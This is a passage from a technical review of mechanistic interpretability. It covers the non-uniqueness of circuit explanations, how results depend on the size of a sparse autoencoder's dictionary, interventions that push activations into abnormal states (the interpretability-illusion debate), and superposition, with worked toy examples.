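Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion because they think an implementation needs to generalise only if it is to be a good explanation. They even find the proof useful, since it in effect gives a method for controlling a network through the variables of any chosen algorithm.

A third response is to penalise complexity, so that a simple translation counts for more than an elaborate one with the same score. In the experiments on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer translation worked throughout training, but one- or two-layer translations reached perfect accuracy only as training advanced. Nobody knows how much extra accuracy should justify a given increase in complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and they proposed several measures of complexity but never settled on one.

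Comparing results with those from untrained networks avoids having to decide how heavily to penalise a flexible translation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found statistically "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper recommends running the whole analysis again on a randomised copy of the network and counting as evidence only the amount by which the original network scores higher. By this standard, the flexible translation's score of 100% on a trained Pythia model provides no evidence, because it also scores 100% on an untrained one. The paper calls this test a low bar, and a method can pass it while many explanations still fit the results.

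### Many circuits in one small network

Banning elaborate translations doesn't make explanations unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used only groups of neurons and still found tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

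They first ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. One neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which activations count as true. For example, if a neuron's activation is A + B, its value is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible inputs. The neuron is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as true, and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do.

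They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

A search found 159 perfect alignments, in which groups of neurons matched an algorithm's intermediate variables under every interchange intervention. These included some for each algorithm.

These counts make the situation look worse than it is. Two explanations count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and two circuits may differ by a single connection. The neuron that computes A + B can be described completely as counting the true inputs, and it is ambiguous only if we insist that it must be a logic gate. The finding that two different algorithms both passed the field's strictest test is harder to dismiss.

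Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, which gives some hope that models that have to do many things with limited space will have fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation.

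*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons for finding several explanations: underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between descriptions, and overdetermination, where a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the output. If the XOR network computes its answer twice, both circuits are real, and the only mistake is to call either of them *the* circuit. More targeted interventions, such as disabling one circuit and checking whether the other still produces the answer, would reveal this duplication, which stricter limits on what counts as an explanation would hide.

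Méloux and colleagues also consider whether a unique explanation is desirable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats a class of equivalent alignments as one interpretation. This is reasonable when the alternatives predict the same result for every possible intervention on the network. It is less reasonable when someone wants to edit the network, because alignments in different neurons imply different edits. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

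### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

A further problem with circuits built from features is that researchers have to choose how many features to look for. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a fixed size, and some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 small.

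In one experiment, researchers inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well the result reconstructed the activations. If the error fell, the inserted feature had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the dictionary now represented the same information twice. Features whose directions had no close match in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

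Small dictionaries are incomplete, but large ones can merge separate features into one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, activates only one at a time. Since training rewards using few features at once, it favours a "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

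To test whether this happens in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein became a mixture of science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given a description of the parts, a language model picked out the right original feature from five options 73% of the time. However, the decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

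The choice of dictionary changes causal claims. Suppose a network represents a blue square by adding a direction for blue to a direction for square. If a smaller dictionary has a feature for each, we can remove "blue" and leave "square" in place. If a larger dictionary has a single "blue square" feature instead, ablating it removes both. When the output depends only on colour, the two ablations change it by the same amount, but the second leads us to attribute the change to a feature that also includes shape, which is irrelevant. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary to suit the task, and are unsure whether a uniquely correct set of features exists.

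Explanations may agree more at a coarser level. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work on separately trained autoencoders, which found that individual features varied but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A claim about a subspace could therefore still hold under a different dictionary, even if a claim about one direction in it did not.

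### Two inputs that are always equal

An explanation can also be wrong because two possible causes always vary together across the inputs tested. For example, a network might have two inputs, x1 and x2. One hidden unit, h1, copies x1, another copies x2, and the output y copies h1, so x2 has no effect on y.

Now suppose we use only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). We propose an algorithm in which B copies A and C copies B, and we align A with x2, B with h1 and C with y. The algorithm predicts the right values on both inputs. It also predicts the effect of setting h1. For example, when the input is (0, 0), setting h1 to 1 makes y equal 1, and setting B to 1 makes C equal 1. The algorithm passes every test of this kind, yet it treats x2 as the cause of the output.

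The mistake shows up on the input (1, 0). The algorithm predicts 0, because x2 is 0, but the network outputs 1.

We could restrict the explanation to cases where x1 = x2. Its predictions would then be correct, but it would still credit the wrong input. Even on (1, 1), x1 produces the output and x2 doesn't, so the problem isn't just that any explanation might fail on new inputs. We could detect the error by overwriting each input separately. The tests missed it because they intervened only on the hidden variable.

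*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes the same problem in networks given three handwritten digits in red or green ink. In all the images available to the auditor, the ink was red exactly when the digit was 5 or more. Each digit had its own binary unit, which could have been tracking either the ink colour or whether the digit was 5 or more, and observation alone could not distinguish the two. The explanation that the task was designed to produce mispredicted the results of 52% of small interventions.

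### What a causal claim should state

Several papers from 2026 propose that researchers say more clearly which alternatives their evidence rules out. In causal inference, a quantity is called "identified" if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the quantity each claim is about, the interventions that would measure it, and the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. They compare these explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet can distinguish the filings, but looking at them or weighing them cannot. How small the set of explanations needs to be depends on the purpose. Finding a subspace that contains the relevant concepts may be enough to steer a model, but editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from the rest.

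In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. In a typical case, the write-up of a patching experiment refers to "the circuit". The figure depends on how the annotators interpreted ordinary verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues say the gap between claims and evidence may reflect loose terminology more than unreliable results.

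Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a rule modelled on econometrics. A paper should say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. Some of the assumptions they list are these:

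| Method | Assumption | Evidence that it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal pathway | Backup heads |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features cannot be broken down further | The Einstein feature |
| Causal abstraction | The search finds real alignments, not artefacts | Perfect scores on untrained models |
| Probing with ablation | Ablation removes the whole concept | Information that a linear probe cannot find |

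An audit of ten well-known papers found that none had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit of 30 papers, with two people coding each one, also found no such sections.

The second result shows very little, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and none of its sections. The audit can show that authors don't state their assumptions in abstracts, but not that they leave them out of the papers. The two coders also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, not much more than expected by chance. For the first audit, one person read ten papers that Lin and Liu had picked, so it can't show how common the omission is either. They acknowledge this and say that their case doesn't rest on the counts.

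A paper can test its explanation without having a section on identification. Wang and colleagues had no such section, but they tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it wasn't. Lin and Liu also overstate what follows from the autoencoder results when they say that, without a canonical dictionary, the decomposition is arbitrary up to a rotation. More than half of the features in Leask and colleagues' larger dictionary had a close match in the smaller one. Still, the proposed rule is easy to follow, and it would let readers see which explanations the authors had excluded by experiment and which by assumption, though it would not reduce the number of explanations that fit.

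### Causal relevance and causal role

An experiment can show that a part affects the output without showing what the part does. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. In their example, suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The sudden loss seems to disturb other regions that can work without it once they have adjusted. The silencing experiment alone would suggest that the region produces the song. Self-repair creates a similar difficulty in language models, because the measured effect includes the response of the rest of the network.

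To establish a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation it is supposed to perform, then predicting where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change and in which direction, and which will stay the same. For example, patching the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small changes the answer, which shows only that they are relevant. The evidence for their role is that patching them also changed where the name mover heads read from. A head that only raised the score of "Mary" could have had the same effect on the answer without changing where the name movers read from.

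Interventions can also reveal how several parts work together. In one study that Hu and colleagues describe, mice had to remember a planned movement for a short time, and neurons on both sides of the brain were active while they waited. Each side might have kept the plan by itself, or the two might have depended on each other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the wait ended. Either side could therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone could not have shown this, since that side might have recovered without the other's help.

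## Interventions that push a network into states it never enters

Ablation and patching replace activations in a running network, and researchers take the result as evidence of how the network normally works. This assumes that the network could have reached the altered state by itself. Often it couldn't have, even when all the inserted activations came from ordinary runs.

### Normal parts in an abnormal combination

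Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose a layer has two activations, and on ordinary inputs the point (h1, h2) always lies within a distance r of some centre. Measured from that centre, one input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Patching the first number from the first run into the second run gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

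√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

An intervention can set two activations to values that are each normal but that no input produces together. Similarly, some adults are two metres tall and some weigh 45 kilograms, but hardly any adults who are two metres tall weigh that little.

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single coordinates is guaranteed to produce a normal activation only if every normal value of one coordinate can occur with every normal value of the others. If the set of normal activations is convex (without dents or gaps), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, or some swaps will land outside it. Replacing a layer's activations at every position avoids the problem because the source input put the layer in that state. Replacing one head's output or one direction mixes two runs, so it can produce a state the network never enters.

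Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations from normal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tested mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations, and rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder. They tested the third method, distributed alignment search, on the price task in Alpaca. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move the points in one cloud to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from normal ones than two sets of normal activations were from each other. This was true of the autoencoder even though nobody had changed a feature. They stress that these departures don't by themselves invalidate the methods.

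### Departures that make no difference

A departure does not affect the output if nothing later in the network responds to it. A change v has no effect through a weight matrix W if it lies in the null space of W, meaning that Wv = 0. For example, if the next layer depends only on h1 + h2, the change (1, −1) is in the null space because it raises one activation by as much as it lowers the other.

The behavioural null space extends this idea from a matrix to any function ψ, such as the whole of the rest of the network. Relative to a set X of activations, it contains every change v for which

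ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Suppose a later neuron becomes active only when h2 is above 0, and h2 is between −6 and −5 for every activation in X. Adding 1 to h2 then has no effect, so this change is in the behavioural null space even though the neuron takes h2 as input. Adding 10 switches the neuron on, so that change is outside the behavioural null space. Unlike in an ordinary null space, the size of a change matters as well as its direction.

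A new combination of values can also be harmless. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a variable affects the output only through its sign, but its size normally correlates with a second variable. Replacing its value with one of the same sign from another input may create a pair of values that never occurs without intervention, but the output stays the same.

### Departures that wake unused pathways

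Grant and colleagues call other departures pernicious because such departures can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the network never uses in normal operation. Their example has three neurons that read four activations, and ReLU again turns negative numbers into zero.

u1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network answers A if the three add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two ordinary activations. The average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), so adding this vector to a B activation should change the answer to A.

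| Activation | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both shifts succeed, but the first works only through u3, which is inactive for all four ordinary activations. Someone who looked only at the answers couldn't tell the two successes apart.

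As one safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the shifted activation to the nearest weighted average of ordinary A activations. For the first B this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which no longer activates u3, and the network answers B again. But the second B moves to the same point, so the safeguard also undoes the success that came through an ordinary neuron. The network classifies this point as B even though it is the exact average of the two A activations, so an average of normal activations can itself be abnormal.

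An intervention may also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. In an extended version of the example, B has a constant score of 0.25, and a third answer, C, has the score u3 + c − 1, where c is a signal from the context. Normally u3 is zero, so C can win only if c is above 1.25. After the first shift, u3 is 0.5 and C wins whenever c is above 0.75. An experiment in which c stays below 0.75 would miss this change. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, but nobody can test every context.

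### Why harm depends on the claim

The same departure from the network's normal states can invalidate one claim without affecting another. If the next layer receives only the sum h1 + h2, adding 1 to h1 and subtracting 1 from h2 doesn't affect a claim about that layer's input, but it does affect a claim about how much each activation contributes. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer. If adding a vector makes the network answer A by acting through u3, that route doesn't matter to a claim that the vector produces the answer, but it matters a great deal to a claim that the network normally recognises A in this way.

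Therefore, no complete list of harmless departures holds for every claim. Researchers may even want to move activations within a supposed null space to check that the output doesn't change.

Grant and colleagues' partial remedy is to keep all departures from ordinary activations small. They add a term to the training loss of alignment search that penalises the distance between the patched activation and an average of ordinary activations. This average covers inputs for which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patch should produce. In Alpaca, a small weight on this term brought patched activations closer to normal without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

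On an artificial task with ten classes, they trained with a version of this term alone, without rewarding the right answers. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9% instead of 99.7%. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes outside the training set. But Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The average used as the target may itself be abnormal.

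### An illusion made from two directions

Alignment search looks for any direction that produces the predicted answer, so it may well find an unused pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h2 + h3

The first activation varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so its direction is called disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so its direction is called dormant. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

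We now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the sum of the first two directions scaled to length 1. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), whose readout along v is 4/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although h3 is still 1.

| What the patch replaces | Activation | Output |
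|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The patch uses the variation in h1 to push h2 away from zero. Patching h1 and h2 together has no effect, because the two diagonal directions change the output by +4 and −4, which cancel.

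We could therefore describe the network as having two active pathways that cancel each other out, rather than one dormant pathway. In suitably rotated coordinates, the diagonal direction takes over the role of h3. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this toy network, but argue that in a language model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, which seem to have different functions.

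### The illusion in GPT-2

MLPs have many disconnected directions, which are directions in the neurons' activation space that don't affect the MLP's output. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues used alignment search on the indirect object task to find a direction for which of the two names comes first. They searched both the residual stream after layer 8 and the neurons of that layer's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to this task. The table shows how much patching reduced the logit difference and, in brackets, the proportion of answers it flipped. A reduction of 100% would make the two names' logits equal.

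| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% (0%) | 124% (55%) |
| The learned direction | 47% (4%) | 141% (75%) |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63%) |
| Only the rest of it | 0% (0%) | 14% (0.4%) |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP nearly halved the logit difference, although patching all the neurons slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of its effect. For the residual stream direction, "later components" means the three name mover heads, and removing the part they don't read made little difference. The S-inhibition heads also write to this direction, as the known circuit predicts.

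These tests used new names and sentence templates, so the MLP direction wasn't fitted only to particular names. Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on an MLP with random weights. Adding the change in its output to that of the real MLP reduced the logit difference even more, so the MLP's position in the network seems to matter more than what it has learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it.

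The effect was stronger for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a learned direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but patching the whole MLP or only the effective part of the direction did almost nothing. Editing an MLP's weights to change a fact may likewise work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

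### The reply and what remains in dispute

Several researchers who developed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that activations normally vary in directions that later weights ignore. A direction that faithfully describes this variation will usually have a disconnected part, so having one isn't evidence of a fault.

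They support this by applying the test to h3, the real pathway in the toy network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

That result depends on using a vector of length less than 1, which shrinks the patch. When the same part is scaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments, it gives 5 and h3 passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the network has a single output and the effective parts of both directions lie on the same line, so the test can't distinguish them in the toy network. It can distinguish directions better in GPT-2, where an MLP has 768 outputs.

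Wu and colleagues also object to the language-model evidence. The MLP direction flipped only about 4% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything, while the residual stream direction flipped 70% in their own run. They add that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probabilities of the two names start at 50.5% and 49.5%, a shift of a quarter of a percentage point halves the logit difference. But in GPT-2 the average difference started at about 3.3, so a 47% reduction lowers the odds from roughly 27 to 1 to 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reasonably count that as a large effect for one component, since circuits usually spread a signal over several.

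The objection to the factual experiments is stronger because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the source's answer, and there is little reason to expect it to work for other facts.

Neither side thinks GPT-2 normally gets information about which name came first from this MLP. They disagree about whether alignment search was misleading or its low accuracy had already shown this. It is also unsettled how often such directions occur in practice, and when to call a pathway dormant rather than say that two active pathways cancel. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely because it would have to happen in so many MLPs, but they can't rule it out for any particular one.

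### Checks for an experimenter

Researchers can take some precautions before intervening. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because information from earlier components has to pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, so that values from different inputs combine more freely. This brings the set of normal activations closer to a box, but low dependence doesn't guarantee that every combination is normal.

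Patching the whole activation at the same place involves no training, so it provides a reference for a learned direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the effects are approximately linear. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposite effect, as with the two diagonal directions in the toy network.

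The usual training loss rewards ever larger effects, so it favours such parts. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a learned direction in the last activation before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess at this activation, across fourteen models, by training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input.

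By this standard, even the direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a somewhat inflated effect, at 141% compared with 124% for the whole activation. The comparison can reveal an inflated effect, but a direction whose effect isn't inflated may still not represent the variable. The comparison also can't distinguish a dormant pathway from two real pathways whose effects cancel.

Another check measures how far the patched activation is from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags activations beyond a set distance and classifies those with large effects as pernicious.

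Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested several distance measures against known answers. They planted extra pathways in four language models, set so that no test prompt would activate them, then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are", and "he" or "she". The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a success that needed a planted pathway above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

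| Check | Pathway pushes single neurons out of their normal range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons within their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving them towards ordinary patterns | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

A patched activation's distance from normal activations was often worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from those that relied on a planted pathway. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger shift. A patched activation that looks normal may therefore still work through the wrong mechanism.

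Their own check reruns the patched network while holding each neuron in later layers within the range it has on ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. In Grant and colleagues' example, the check would hold u3 at zero and the answer A would disappear. The check is much less reliable when each neuron is within its range but the combination is unusual, which is the problem of the circle again, in a later layer. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, and self-repair can distort the result.

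Alignment search readily found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained the search on the pronoun task with the more visible kinds of planted pathway present, 81 to 100% of its successes relied on them. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activations in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. But when they excluded the genuine directions from the search, at least 92% of the remaining successes used the planted pathways despite the penalty.

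In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The main exception came when Liu and Chen barred alignment search in Qwen2.5-7B from using either the direction it normally finds or the strongest direction of variation. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of its 154 successes then depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion had flagged 80 to 94% of the cases with neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those with every neuron in range. The low figures for standard interventions are therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that involve out-of-range neurons on these tasks, but almost no evidence against those that work with every neuron in range.

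## Features that share the same activation space

An intervention can change more than its target even when it keeps the network in ordinary states, because moving an activation along one feature's direction also changes the readouts along any directions that overlap with it. Some overlap is unavoidable under superposition, since the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Why extra features fit

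*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

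Rare features can share space because they seldom get in each other's way. Suppose one number has to store two features, each of which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0:

h = f1 − f2

A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel out and the network misses both. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected squared error as 2p². Storing only the first feature, and always treating the second as absent, gives an error of p. If each feature is active 5% of the time (p = 0.05), sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. But sharing needs a nonlinear step, such as turning negative numbers into zero. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

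Features can share an activation space more easily when it has more dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that a network can store and read out exponentially many features. The number that can be active at once is more tightly limited. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads every combination accurately needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of that number.

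Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what their results implied for real networks, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits the idea with prompting the use of learned dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders. Later evidence is encouraging but indirect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that language models show strong superposition and match a toy model's prediction that error is inversely proportional to width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 against a predicted 1. But this analysis treats tokens as the features and examines only the weights that produce the logits, so Shi and colleagues don't think it establishes why error falls with width in the rest of the network. They also cite evidence that some quantities lie along curves or take up several dimensions, which a single direction can't capture.

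In the models that *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes, narrow networks left some features out even though all were equally common, while wide networks represented every feature with some overlap.

### Three directions in a plane

Consider three features whose directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart:

w1 = (1, 0)

w2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

w3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. If only feature 2 is active, with a value of 1, the activation is w2. The readout along w2 is 1, and the readouts along the other two directions are −0.5. These unwanted readouts are interference. A later layer that sets negative numbers to zero would remove the interference and recover feature 2 exactly.

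There are two ways one might remove feature 1. Projecting out its direction is the usual recipe for setting a readout to zero:

h̃ = h − (w1·h) w1

Subtracting its contribution uses the feature's value, x1, instead:

h̃ = h − x1 w1

| Case | Activation | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 2 active | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| The same, direction 1 projected out | (0, 0.87) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
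| Features 1 and 2 active | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The same, direction 1 projected out | (0, 0.87) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| The same, feature 1's contribution subtracted | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

In the first case feature 1 is absent, but projecting out its direction still lowers feature 2's readout from 1 to 0.75, because part of w2 lies along w1. When both features are active, subtracting w1 leaves the activation that feature 2 produces alone. Feature 2's readout rises from 0.5 to 1 because feature 1 no longer interferes with it, while feature 2's own contribution stays the same.

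Removing a direction is therefore different from removing a feature. Removing the feature requires knowing its value, but interference can make the readout differ from that value. In the third row, feature 1 has a value of 1 but a readout of 0.5.

Finding a feature's value requires knowing the directions of the other features and assuming something about which combinations can occur. The three directions sum to zero, so the values (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (0, 0, −1) all produce the same activation. Only the first fits if values can't be negative and at least one feature is always off. If all three features are equally active, the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

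If the dictionary is wrong, ablation subtracts the wrong vector. For example, a dictionary that contained a single feature in the direction (0.5, 0.87), like the "blue square" feature of a larger dictionary, could account for the third row with that feature alone. Ablating it would then remove features 1 and 2 together.

### Neurons, erasure, steering and autoencoders

Ablating a neuron removes a direction that the network's design happens to single out. If the two entries in the example are neurons and only feature 2 is active, setting the second neuron to zero leaves (−0.5, 0). The readouts of features 2 and 3 are then both 0.25, so later layers can't distinguish feature 2 from feature 3.

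Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic. Superposition makes them inevitable, but they can also occur without it. A rotation can mix two perpendicular features in each neuron, as in the "p and q" network that needed new coordinates. Shi and colleagues describe research in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron even though there were more than enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

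*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) illustrates how widely a concept can be spread. The researchers had to reverse the signs of some 200 to 500 entries associated with a concept before the scores of the related tokens fell. Reversing a separate set of entries had no effect. This shows that the concept depends on a particular set of entries, though other concepts may depend on the same ones.

Concept erasure, as in the amnesic probing of BERT, projects out directions. In the plane, erasing the directions of features 1 and 2 leaves nothing, so feature 3 disappears too. The damage is usually much smaller in a large space. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, projecting out one reduces the other's readout by 1%. But the losses can add up over many erased directions. Elazar and colleagues controlled for this by deleting the same number of random directions. This control is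 useful but imperfect, because the directions a probe selects may overlap more than random ones with features the model uses.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Adding w1 when only feature 2 is active gives (0.5, 0.87), the activation the network would produce if both features were present. Feature 2's readout falls to 0.5, but the network must also handle this interference on ordinary inputs. Adding 2w1 instead lowers the readout to zero, so a later ReLU would output zero, as if feature 2 were absent.

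A sparse autoencoder estimates each feature's value, so ablating a feature with an estimated value of zero changes nothing. That avoids the mistake in the table's second row, but it may not avoid the one in the fourth. A simple encoder that takes the readout and replaces negative numbers with zero would estimate feature 1 at 0.5 instead of 1, and subtracting 0.5w1 gives the same result as projecting out the direction. To avoid this mistake, the autoencoder would need accurate values as well as the right directions.

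### Tests of isolation

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to measure whether an intervention changes one property and leaves others alone. For example, a researcher patches the supposed continent feature from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and uses two scores:

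Cause = proportion of prompts about the target property where the answer changes to the source's

Iso = proportion of prompts about other properties where the answer stays the same

The overall score is their average. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, using the best layer for each method.

| What the intervention replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
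| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions from an erasure probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected entries of the activation | 52.2% | 49.8% |
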